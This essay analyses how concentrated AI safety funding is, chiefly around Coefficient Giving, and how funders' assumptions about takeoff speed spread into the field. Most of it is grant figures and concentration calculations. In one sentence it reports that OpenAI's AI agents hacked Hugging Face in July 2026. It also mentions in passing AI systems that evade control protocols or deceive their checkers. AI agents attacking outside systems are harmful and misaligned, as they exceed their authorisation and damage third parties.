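# Funder concentration and shared takeoff assumptions in AI safety philanthropy

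## Takeoff speed and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. AI companies run their own safety teams, and some governments fund research. The rest of the field depends on philanthropy, most of it from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

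A funder works from a worldview, a linked set of beliefs about when powerful AI will come, how it will develop, how dangerous it is and what would help. It includes beliefs about takeoff, the period when AI passes human ability. If most of a field's grants are based on one worldview, and that worldview is wrong about takeoff, much of the field may have prepared for the wrong future. More funders wouldn't necessarily fix this, because new funders can hold the same beliefs as the old one. A single funder can also spread its grants over several views of the future.

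### Takeoff and timelines

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long that takes. A fast takeoff lasts between a few days and about a year, which leaves little time to react. Some fast takeoffs are discontinuous, meaning they include a sudden jump in ability. A slow takeoff lasts several years or more and passes through visible stages, such as systems that can do part of a researcher's job, or serious but not catastrophic accidents that people can study.

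Timelines, as distinct from takeoff speed, are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy's own researchers distinguished the two. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith led the team that examined the beliefs behind its grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of the hypotheses under study: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." "Soon" refers to timelines and "fast" to takeoff.

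The difference matters because human-level AI could arrive later and still give far less warning before AI goes far beyond human ability. Suppose human-level AI arrives at the start of 2028 and takes six years to reach that point, or arrives in the middle of 2033 and takes six months. Both paths get there at the start of 2034. On the first path, a doctoral student who graduates at the start of 2031 would have three years to experiment on human-level systems. On the second, the student would spend two and a half years on weaker systems, guessing how their successors will behave, and then have half a year with human-level ones.

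Takeoff speed affects which projects are worth funding. Training is the clearest example of work that takes years to produce results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme with five fellows. As Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) recounts, that programme became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which now trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. A similar grant made today would also need years to produce results, and a short timeline followed by a fast takeoff would not leave enough time.

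The value of learning from accidents depends more directly on takeoff speed. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab that Coefficient Giving funds, helped to investigate. Such an investigation is very valuable if AI systems improve gradually over years, because developers can apply what they learn from one failure before the next, but its findings would come too late if the next generation of systems were beyond anyone's control within months.

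Other work gains value when there is no warning. Redwood also designs protocols meant to keep an AI system in check even if it tries to evade them. A protocol that is ready to install would be very valuable in a takeoff lasting a few months, since nobody would have time to invent one. In a takeoff lasting six years, developers could build better protocols for the actual systems, and much of the early work would be obsolete, though it would still have some value. A funder who has to choose between a doctoral programme and a set of emergency procedures is therefore partly choosing which takeoff speed to prepare for, even if nobody describes the choice that way.

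Most public statements by funders cover timelines but not takeoff. In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. The organization's other AI teams work by theme and "hedge across different possible timelines", according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Both descriptions concern when transformative AI will arrive, and neither shows whether Coefficient Giving expects takeoff to last six months or six years.

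### The main funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest whose latest edition is dated 1 November, is the most complete public list of who pays for AI safety. Manifund is itself a small funder. Anyone can propose a project on its website, and regrantors, people with a budget to give away, decide on their own which projects to fund.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder on the list. It supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors but also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has distributed money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn since 2019. In its "S-process", several recommenders state how much they value each additional dollar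 to each applicant, and an algorithm combines their answers.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a programme on "AI resilience" that covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. The Astralis Foundation, with one entity in Britain and one in Sweden, pools money from well over a dozen donors and refuses gifts from the major AI companies and their employees.

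Among the smaller funders, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which a former BlackRock portfolio manager set up in 2023, tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for academic research. BlueDot Impact runs courses and since 2026 has made many small, fast grants. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, runs a simpler variant of the S-process for several donors at once. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund opened in September 2026 with a pledge of €50 million from the investor Jan Beckers. In August, the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had for years been a standard source of small grants to individuals.

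### How much they give

By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts its expected 2026 giving to all causes at about $2 billion, so AI safety accounts for roughly half.

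The table below gives Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars, for the six funders it expects to be largest in 2026. The July column comes from the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and the other two come from the November edition.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, as estimated in July | 2026, as estimated in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
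| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 64 |

Seven smaller funders add about $32 million for 2025 and $138 million for 2026, bringing the total to roughly $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Part of the increase comes from AI company wealth, including the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reports that investment as worth billions at the company's flotation in November.

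For 2025, Coefficient Giving counts $351 million and Manifund counts $409 million (rounded to $400 million in the July edition). The two figures measure different things. Coefficient Giving added up its commitments to three lines of work, and its label for the total doesn't mention AI policy, which it also funds. Manifund had no access to Coefficient Giving's internal accounts, so it added up two public lists of grants: $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI fund and $85.0 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund.

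The second list is too broad for this purpose. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page, that fund pays for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including academic research on global catastrophes and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good using evidence and reason. Only some of that work is AI safety fieldbuilding, so counting all of it raises Manifund's total.

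Grants missing from the public lists lower the count. Coefficient Giving's $351 million is larger than the whole Navigating Transformative AI list for that year, which Manifund takes as a sign that the public lists understate Coefficient Giving's AI spending. The 2026 list is also missing large grants. On 1 November it showed $240.6 million for the year so far, but it left out three grants that Coefficient Giving had announced elsewhere: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization; more than $70 million for Redwood; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is establishing. Together, these three grants are about as large as everything on the list. The two counts for 2025 are fairly close partly because two errors offset each other, so the difference between them is not reliable.

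What the $1 billion figure for 2026 covers has also changed. In a spring hiring notice, Coefficient Giving said it was allocating around $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risk. In May, Muehlhauser (2026), who works there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors Coefficient Giving advises. By September the figure was over $1 billion for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, with a separate figure of more than $150 million so far for biosecurity. The September description is the better guide because it is later and narrower, and it implies that the $1 billion in the table is, if anything, low.

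### The Herfindahl index

Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. Economists' standard measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl index, applies to grants without change. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. A field with a single funder scores 1, and one with ten equal funders scores 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score, which is usually easier to picture.

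The July figures for 2025 make a short worked example. Coefficient Giving had 400, Longview 60, SFF about 34 and Macroscopic 30, for a total of 524. The shares are 76.3%, 11.5%, 6.5% and 5.7%, and the squares are:

0.583 + 0.013 + 0.004 + 0.003 = 0.60

That is equivalent to 1.7 funders of equal size. Almost all of the score comes from Coefficient Giving's share, because squaring makes small shares negligible. Using the November figures and every funder for which Manifund gives an amount lowers the 2025 index to 0.54, or 1.8 equal funders, and Coefficient Giving's share to 72%. Replacing the 409 with the organization's own figure of 351 gives an index of 0.50. For every reasonable choice of 2025 inputs, the result is equivalent to about two equal funders or fewer.

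The July estimates for 2026 were 1,000 for Coefficient Giving, 350 for Longview, 250 for the OpenAI Foundation, 100 for Macroscopic and 30 for SFF. These give an index of 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 equal funders. The November estimates for the same five funders give 0.43, slightly more concentrated, mainly because Manifund cut its figure for Longview. Adding Astralis and the seven smaller funders lowers the index to 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. Coefficient Giving's share is then 54%.

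| Year and inputs | Coefficient Giving's share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, July figures, four funders | 76% | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 2025, November figures, eight funders | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026, July estimates, five funders | 58% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 2026, November estimates, five funders | 62% | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 2026, November estimates, thirteen funders | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

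On the most complete lists, concentration fell considerably between 2025 and 2026, even though Coefficient Giving more than doubled its giving. Much of the fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, the 2026 index would be 0.42. The Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under its AI resilience programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. The $250 million figure is Manifund's extrapolation. If the Foundation ends the year at $130 million, the index would be 0.36.

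Longview's figure is also uncertain. In July, Manifund based its estimate on a running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubled the increase to cover a full year. In November, it used a $200 million target from a Longview hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The two estimates differ by $150 million, which is more than either SFF or Macroscopic expects to give. Some of the smaller figures are guesses. AISTOF publishes no yearly figures, so its $15 million for 2025 comes from Trace, a funding database that Manifund also runs and whose notes describe such totals as "best guesses for funders that don't report donations".

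### What the index misses

Some money appears twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons has a row, and so do several of the funders whose money it distributes. Manifund thinks the overlap doesn't much change the overall picture, and that seems right for the field's total. It matters a little more for concentration, because it can hide a common source. SFF used to distribute only Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Coefficient Giving, supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round for 2026. Moving that $29 million to Coefficient Giving's row raises the 2026 index from 0.33 to 0.35.

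Advised money is harder to attribute to a single funder. Longview mostly recommends grants that other people pay for, and Coefficient Giving does the same on a large scale. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before the organization took its current name, reports that it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. These gifts should be counted by donor when assessing the risk that a donor loses interest or a fortune. When assessing shared takeoff assumptions, they should be counted by adviser, because the adviser's beliefs steer the money. A table of who paid would therefore understate Coefficient Giving's influence.

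The shares also cover only philanthropy. The table excludes the salaries and computing costs of AI companies' own safety research. It also excludes most government money and Nvidia's promise in October 2026 of computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on AI agents. Including all of this would reduce Coefficient Giving's share by an unknown amount, because companies seldom separate safety from the rest of their research budgets.

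The index also doesn't measure how much each grantee depends on a single funder. Suppose a field has two equal funders and ten organizations of the same size. In one version, every organization gets half its budget from each funder. In the other, five organizations get their whole budget from the first funder and five from the second. The index is 0.5 in both versions, but if the first funder changes its mind and withdraws, all ten organizations shrink by half in the first version and five close in the second.

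Real grantees fall all along that range. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main supporters. BlueDot has raised $71 million in total, and a little over a third of that, $25.6 million, came from a single three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, but they don't always manage this. Muehlhauser lists the wish to diversify among the reasons good organizations still have funding gaps, and notes that money from elsewhere is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving. An organization that limits its dependence on the largest funder may therefore have to stay smaller than that funder would like.

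Separate funders can also be exposed to the same shock. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and the AI companies' employees do. A crash in the value of those companies would then reduce the funding in several rows of the table at once.

For takeoff, the most serious gap in the index is that it measures money, not belief. A list of budgets can't reveal a shared error, which is a mistake repeated across several funders, or across all of one funder's grants, because the same belief underlies them. If Longview's $200 million came from twenty donors with equal budgets, counting them separately would lower the 2026 index only from 0.33 to 0.32. If Longview and Coefficient Giving held identical views, counting them as a single funder would change the index much more, raising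 it to 0.45.

The concentration index can also be calculated by view of takeoff instead of by funder. Coefficient Giving says that it spreads its bets and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Suppose, generously, that it split its $1 billion evenly among four teams, each with a different view of takeoff and free to choose its own grants, and that each of the other twelve funders held yet another view. The index for 2026 would then be 0.11, equivalent to nine equal and independent bets. If all thirteen funders and every team inside them instead expected the same takeoff and chose their grants accordingly, the index would be 1, equivalent to a single bet. The budgets are the same in both cases, and the true index presumably lies somewhere between the two.

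## How a large funder's view of takeoff reaches the field

A funder's beliefs about takeoff can spread through a field in five steps. Staff form a view, and that view affects which programmes and calls for proposals the funder launches. Grantmakers look for projects and founders that fit, and applicants try to guess what the grantmakers want. The funder also pays for research on AI progress, which other people use to form their own views. Coefficient Giving's publications document each step to some extent, but they seldom mention takeoff speed, so much of what follows about takeoff is inference.

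### Forming a view

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, before it had examined its reasons in depth. In 2016 it estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, as Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Three years later, co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced a programme of "worldview investigations" in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. He wanted a new team to identify the debatable beliefs that determined which causes the organization prioritized, examine the arguments on both sides and write them up so that outsiders could criticize them. His example was the belief that transformative AI might well arrive by 2036, so the team was testing a belief that already guided grants.

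Carlsmith recalls an early meeting where the team discussed its purpose, which was to let a thoughtful person who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff understand their views on AI, and then either come to agree or show the staff where they were going wrong. The model was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which publishes detailed calculations of how much good malaria nets do. The team knew that most readers would never engage in that much detail, but thought the option should exist.

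"Fast" was the subject of the fewest reports among the four hypotheses in the team's early summary ("soon", "fast", "big" and "bad"). Carlsmith lists three on timelines and only one on takeoff, by Tom Davidson, who asked how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Open Philanthropy put Davidson's report under "AI timelines" in its October 2024 reading list of its staff's work on AI.

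Open Philanthropy also may not have had a single view to pass on. According to the introduction to that reading list, the organization has no "institutional view" on AI, and its programme staff often disagree. The record therefore shows that Open Philanthropy paid people to study takeoff, but not that its grantmakers adopted Davidson's answer.

### Setting up programmes

The link between belief and funding is explicit for transformative AI in general. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* opens with the belief that transformative AI may arrive in the coming decades, and presents the funding as a response. A funder who didn't expect transformative AI for centuries would have little reason to run that programme.

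Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas. It describes two scenarios that "shape our choice of research areas", and staff could ask applicants to connect their proposals to them. In one, AI systems close to human level can do most knowledge work within a few years, and some of them develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. In the other, which describes takeoff without specifying its speed, human-level systems carry out AI research themselves and help to push AI far beyond human ability.

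In a footnote to the call, Open Philanthropy's staff discussed takeoff speed to justify funding basic research, which often takes many years, sometimes decades, before anyone can apply it. They argued that there might be enough time if AI took many years to become dangerously superhuman, or if society chose to slow it down. They added that if progress stayed fast, AI assistants could do much of the research, and work done now could make those assistants more reliable. This is unusually direct evidence that the staff considered takeoff speed when they chose what to fund. But they defended the same research under both a slow and a fast takeoff, so takeoff speed didn't decide between projects.

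The call marks eight research areas as favourites and sets a high bar for three others, including entirely new ways to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), that is, to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Open Philanthropy said the list as a whole was biased towards areas that its grant evaluators knew. That may explain the high bar for new approaches, though a critic might see a takeoff assumption there, since such approaches would have longer to mature in a slow takeoff.

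Beliefs about timelines have had a more visible effect than beliefs about takeoff, most clearly in Claire Zabel's team for short timelines. Coefficient Giving's published descriptions include no team with an equivalent brief for a fast or slow takeoff.

Coefficient Giving also pays others to study takeoff speed. The topic was eligible for funding under its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026. The organization said it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. This gives grantmakers' own beliefs more weight, because they now decide what is missing as well as which proposals are good.

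### Choosing projects and recruiting founders

In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a member of Coefficient Giving's technical team writes that a new grantmaker who wants to prioritize a particular kind of work has a good chance of making a lot of it happen, and that the job is more than sorting through proposals. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, which makes this easier. Much therefore depends on what a few people believe about takeoff, though their beliefs may differ.

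Project Tailwind, which started in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to create new organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes a public call for founders, supported by talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and direct outreach, and lists initiatives the organization would like to see. Funding starts at $200,000 for developing an idea and can exceed $200 million for a large organization. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* encourages founders to propose ideas that aren't on the list, but automatic filters remove proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI.

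Beliefs about takeoff could easily have influenced Coefficient Giving's judgement of which gaps belonged on the list. The choice of founders may matter as much. Coefficient Giving thinks that many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Muehlhauser reports in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many of those employees expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two and then rapidly automate thousands of other jobs. That is close to expecting a fast takeoff. Recruiting founders from AI companies could therefore fill the field with people who expect one, even if no grantmaker selects for that belief.

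Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution plans to use AI systems to automate much of the theoretical and experimental work on alignment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

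The idea may not have come from the funder. In its launch announcement, Resolution set out its own case for a large organization and a target of $100–150 million in initial funding. It argued that if superintelligence is a few years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will have very few exchanges, only six in three years. The founders also wanted to combine several lines of research in one organization, so that partial success in one could fill gaps in another.

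Resolution's plan depends on takeoff speed more than most plans do. It needs a period when AI systems are good enough to do useful alignment research but not yet capable of deceiving the people who check it. Automated research could achieve a great deal if that period lasts three years, but in three weeks Resolution might barely have time to check the first results. The founders admit that automation may not work in time, but they don't estimate how long the period will be. Coefficient Giving's published reasons for the grant are consistent with its staff expecting several such years, expecting very few and wanting to use them well, or trusting Irving.

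Redwood Research is a different case because it already existed and had its own research agenda. Two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million over two years so that it could expand. Coefficient Giving presents the grant as an example of its staff encouraging a grantee to propose bigger plans. By that account, the funder changed the size of Redwood's work but not its subject. The grant still affects the mix of AI safety research, because Redwood's work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems now makes up a larger share of all funded projects.

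### Anticipating the funder

A funder can influence projects that it never discusses with anyone. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, writes that he has "literally been in strategy meetings" where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He attributes this to grantees depending on one funder for their survival. Lewars also runs a fund and acknowledges a conflict of interest, since more donors seeking advice would be good for his business. His remark is about grantees in general, and his fund works on global health, so it isn't evidence about AI safety groups or their views on takeoff.

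Writing for Open Philanthropy, Levine (2018) warned in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* that grantees often fear that criticism could cost them their funding, and that a programme officer's tentative remarks can change a grantee's plans more than the officer intended. Levine listed "distorting their work" among the harms that the organization was still looking for ways to avoid.

A funder that is open about what it wants saves applicants time, but it also shows them what to imitate. In its AI governance call, Coefficient Giving said that knowing the broad perspective behind its AI grants would "likely improve applicants’ odds of success". It added that many strong applicants would hold very different views from most of its staff. An applicant could reasonably conclude that disagreeing would not hurt their application, or that using the funder's vocabulary was still less risky.

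In a hypothetical case, a policy institute is choosing between a five-year study of how regulators should respond as AI gradually takes over more work and a one-year project on emergency powers for governments that face a sudden jump in AI ability. The director thinks the study is more useful but suspects that Coefficient Giving expects a fast takeoff, so the institute proposes the emergency project. The grantmakers never hear about the study. If ten institutes make the same choice, the grantmakers receive ten proposals about emergencies and may take them as independent evidence that the field expects a fast takeoff.

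The directors' guess about the funder's view could also be wrong, since they have only rumour, past grants and statements about timelines to go on. The field could then converge on a takeoff speed that its main funder doesn't believe in.

### Paying for the evidence

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, collects data on computing power, data centres and what AI models can do. People who forecast timelines or takeoff rely heavily on such data, and Epoch has advised the British government and the EU's AI Office. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The entries that give an amount add up to $50.1 million since June 2022, of which $47.8 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and its donor, Jaan Tallinn, gave about $1.2 million between them.

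Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's listed donations is likely to rise. It has approved a three-year, $68 million renewal, which will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity. Epoch's latest listed donation, $22.7 million in October 2026, is a third of that amount and presumably the first annual payment. Adding the other two would bring Coefficient Giving's share to 98%.

The list excludes smaller gifts and Epoch's income from contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so 96% overstates Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income. Epoch also has some protection against interference. It wants full editorial independence over anything it publishes with a partner, it ties only $3.4 million of Coefficient Giving's donations to specific projects, and its staff can choose most of their own questions.

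The funder and the field can rely on the same evidence. When Berger and Oehlsen described how fast AI was advancing, they cited an Epoch estimate that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. Another funder who wanted to check Coefficient Giving's view of AI progress would probably look at Epoch's data too. If a flaw in the data made progress look smoother than it was, both funders would make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

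The evidence documents financial dependence, but it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving pays for answers it likes. Berger and Oehlsen point out that Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest to find arguments that would change its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. It also funded the groups behind two papers with opposing findings on whether language models make biological attacks easier. Whether financial dependence has changed any published finding on takeoff is unknown, though Epoch's editorial policy is evidence that it hasn't.

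### Other explanations for the same grants

Coefficient Giving attributes the recent growth of its AI grants mainly to shorter timelines and an expected wave of new philanthropic money, which organizations will need time to prepare for. The second reason is unrelated to takeoff, and Coefficient Giving is also expanding its funding for global health and farm animal welfare.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to biosecurity grew by 117% between 2024 and 2025, from $30 million to $65 million, while its commitments to AI safety grew by 109%. AI safety is growing faster in 2026, but biosecurity commitments had already more than doubled again by September. The two budgets aren't fully independent, because AI increases biological risk. But takeoff matters less in biosecurity, and commitments there grew about as fast in 2025, so a belief about takeoff can't be the main reason for that year's growth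 in AI safety.

A staff shortage could explain much of the portfolio's shape. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and in May *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* described most of the available capital as waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers. Large grants use little staff time per dollar. In its AI governance call, Coefficient Giving suggested first grants of up to $2 million a year for one or two years. At the top of that range, it would need to investigate 40 new grantees to commit as much as it gave Resolution. An organization short of grantmakers would favour large grants to people it already trusted, whatever it thought about takeoff.

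Donors' own limits also affect which work gets funded. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and to stop entering new causes in the near term. The areas it left or declined to enter included some AI work, such as research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz explained that each area took energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and that he was reluctant to commit these where he lacked conviction. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and some futurist research. Neither announcement attributed the change to a new view of takeoff.

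How far such limits spread depends on how much of the money comes from Good Ventures. One critic estimated in late 2024 that it accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure Muehlhauser disputed. The 2025 totals suggest a lower share, since Open Philanthropy directed over $200 million from other donors out of a total that Lewars puts at over $1 billion. But the critic counted only money that wouldn't have gone to the same grantees anyway, and a list of grants doesn't show which money that is. Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors AI safety grants that it considers two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. If Coefficient Giving's worldview alone determined its recommendations, Good Ventures would already have funded most of those grants.

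Political positioning matters most for policy grants. Berger and Oehlsen want AI safety to remain bipartisan, and Coefficient Giving's new US policy team aims to support "durable cross-partisan coalitions", according to its *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. But Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. Muehlhauser said other donors were willing to fund it and the real shortage was of promising projects. Critics doubted this. By October 2025 Good Ventures was open to a wider range of such work. A shortage of conservative policy groups in 2024 would therefore be weak evidence of what anyone expected from takeoff.

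Reputational caution is harder to separate from the rest. Critics accused Open Philanthropy of avoiding anyone who might say something strange or controversial. Moskovitz considered "PR risk" too narrow a description, because defending a grant was also stressful and took time. Either motive would disadvantage projects that sound odd, and a project that assumes a takeoff of a few weeks may sound odder than one that tests current models. Caution could therefore tilt a portfolio towards slow takeoff even if its grantmakers privately expected a fast one.

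### The monoculture critique

Some critics think the problem is cultural. One argued on an online forum that Open Philanthropy had "an intellectual monoculture" and pressured people around it to conform. According to this critic, colleagues expected people to check with others before acting and criticized action far more readily than inaction. The critic's main example was work on testing models for dangerous abilities and on AI companies' voluntary safety policies. The critic said Open Philanthropy's leaders steered many talented people towards this approach because they trusted the companies too much.

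The critic guessed that Open Philanthropy's staff saw many ways for AI to develop and mainly wanted capable people to think about them. The critic, by contrast, thought superintelligence was coming and the public needed to hear how dangerous the race towards it was. If that guess about the staff is right, the organization's grants resembled one another because its staff shared habits of caution and trusted similar people, and different takeoff forecasts would have changed little. The critic also credited Open Philanthropy with building much of the field, and acknowledged that its gatekeeping may sometimes have prevented harm.

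Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, published clarifications in late 2024 saying that most outside guesses about why the funder had turned down a project were wrong. Open Philanthropy declined most of what it saw, he wrote, often because another funder was a better fit or staff had other priorities that quarter. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all, and its grantees sometimes campaigned for opposite policies. Because staff were so unsure about timelines and which risks mattered most, they had put most of the money into training people and producing basic knowledge rather than advocating specific measures.

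Muehlhauser knew the reasons for individual decisions, which the critic could only guess at. He was less likely to know which ideas people had dropped before applying, and grantees who felt pressure to conform had little reason to tell him. The disagreements he described are real, but they mostly concern policy and the size of the risk. Two grantees can campaign for opposite laws while both assume that AI will take years to pass human ability. If it takes three months instead, either law may come too late.

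## The case for one large funder that hedges within itself

A field with one dominant funder could still prepare for several takeoff speeds if that funder spread its grants across them. On this view, AI safety needs skilled grantmakers and diversified grants, and one large organization can supply both at lower cost than ten small ones.

Hardly anyone argues that AI safety should rely entirely on one large funder, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, doesn't either. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it said that other philanthropists could "correct our blind spots and make new bets", and it has sometimes offered to match their gifts one for one. It also thinks policy groups need donors who suit them, such as recognizably conservative donors for a conservative group or European donors for a group working on European policy. But parts of the case for a single funder are strong, and anyone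 who wants more funders has to answer them.

### Scarce grantmakers and private knowledge

In May 2026 Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The organization routinely hired fewer people in a round than it had planned to, and it extended the deadline for that round because too few people had applied.

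A second large funder wouldn't add to the supply of experienced grantmakers, at least at first, and would probably recruit some from Coefficient Giving. Lewars, who argues for more large funders in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, concedes that a "talent war" is likely and that less experienced foundations would make worse grants in the short term.

The shortage may be easier to relieve than the hiring appeal suggests. Muehlhauser later added that several people his team had hired during or soon after university had moved large sums and helped to set strategy within 18 months. The team could only take on so many newcomers before it needed more experienced managers. That favours an existing organization for now, because it already has some managers, but those newcomers will eventually be able to train others. (Whether part-time recommenders could do much of the work is a separate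 dispute.)

A large funder also knows things that outsiders don't. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and seen the results, and grantees tell a funder about problems they would never publish. When Muehlhauser looked at a recent list of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he had specific information that made him doubt some of the recipients, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same decisions. A new funder would need years to build that knowledge, although Coefficient Giving could share some of it. Private information is therefore a reason for funders to talk to each other, and it favors having a single funder only where confidentiality prevents them from doing so.

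Double funding is a smaller problem. Two funders can each fill the same gap in an organization's budget without knowing about the other's grant, and checking takes time for both. A single funder would notice. But the money isn't lost, because the organization can spend it the following year and ask for less. With so much capital unspent for lack of people to assess projects, overfunding a good organization for a year probably does less damage than never assessing another one.

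One grantmaker can advise many donors, as Coefficient Giving already does. A single expert staff serving all of them would keep most of the advantages above, but its beliefs about takeoff would still shape most of the grants. The case for one large funder therefore also depends on whether an organization can hedge against its own beliefs.

### Worldview diversification

A funder hedges internally when it spreads its grants or teams over several views of the future. Open Philanthropy had a well-developed theory of a similar practice, which Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* defined as "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". By "worldview" he meant a broad set of debatable beliefs, moral as well as factual, that favours one kind of giving. One such belief is that the suffering of chickens matters a great deal.

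Karnofsky began with the argument against hedging, which is that a funder that only wants to do as much good as possible on average should apparently put all its money behind its best guess. An investor diversifies partly to avoid bankruptcy, but a foundation that achieves nothing faces no comparable penalty.

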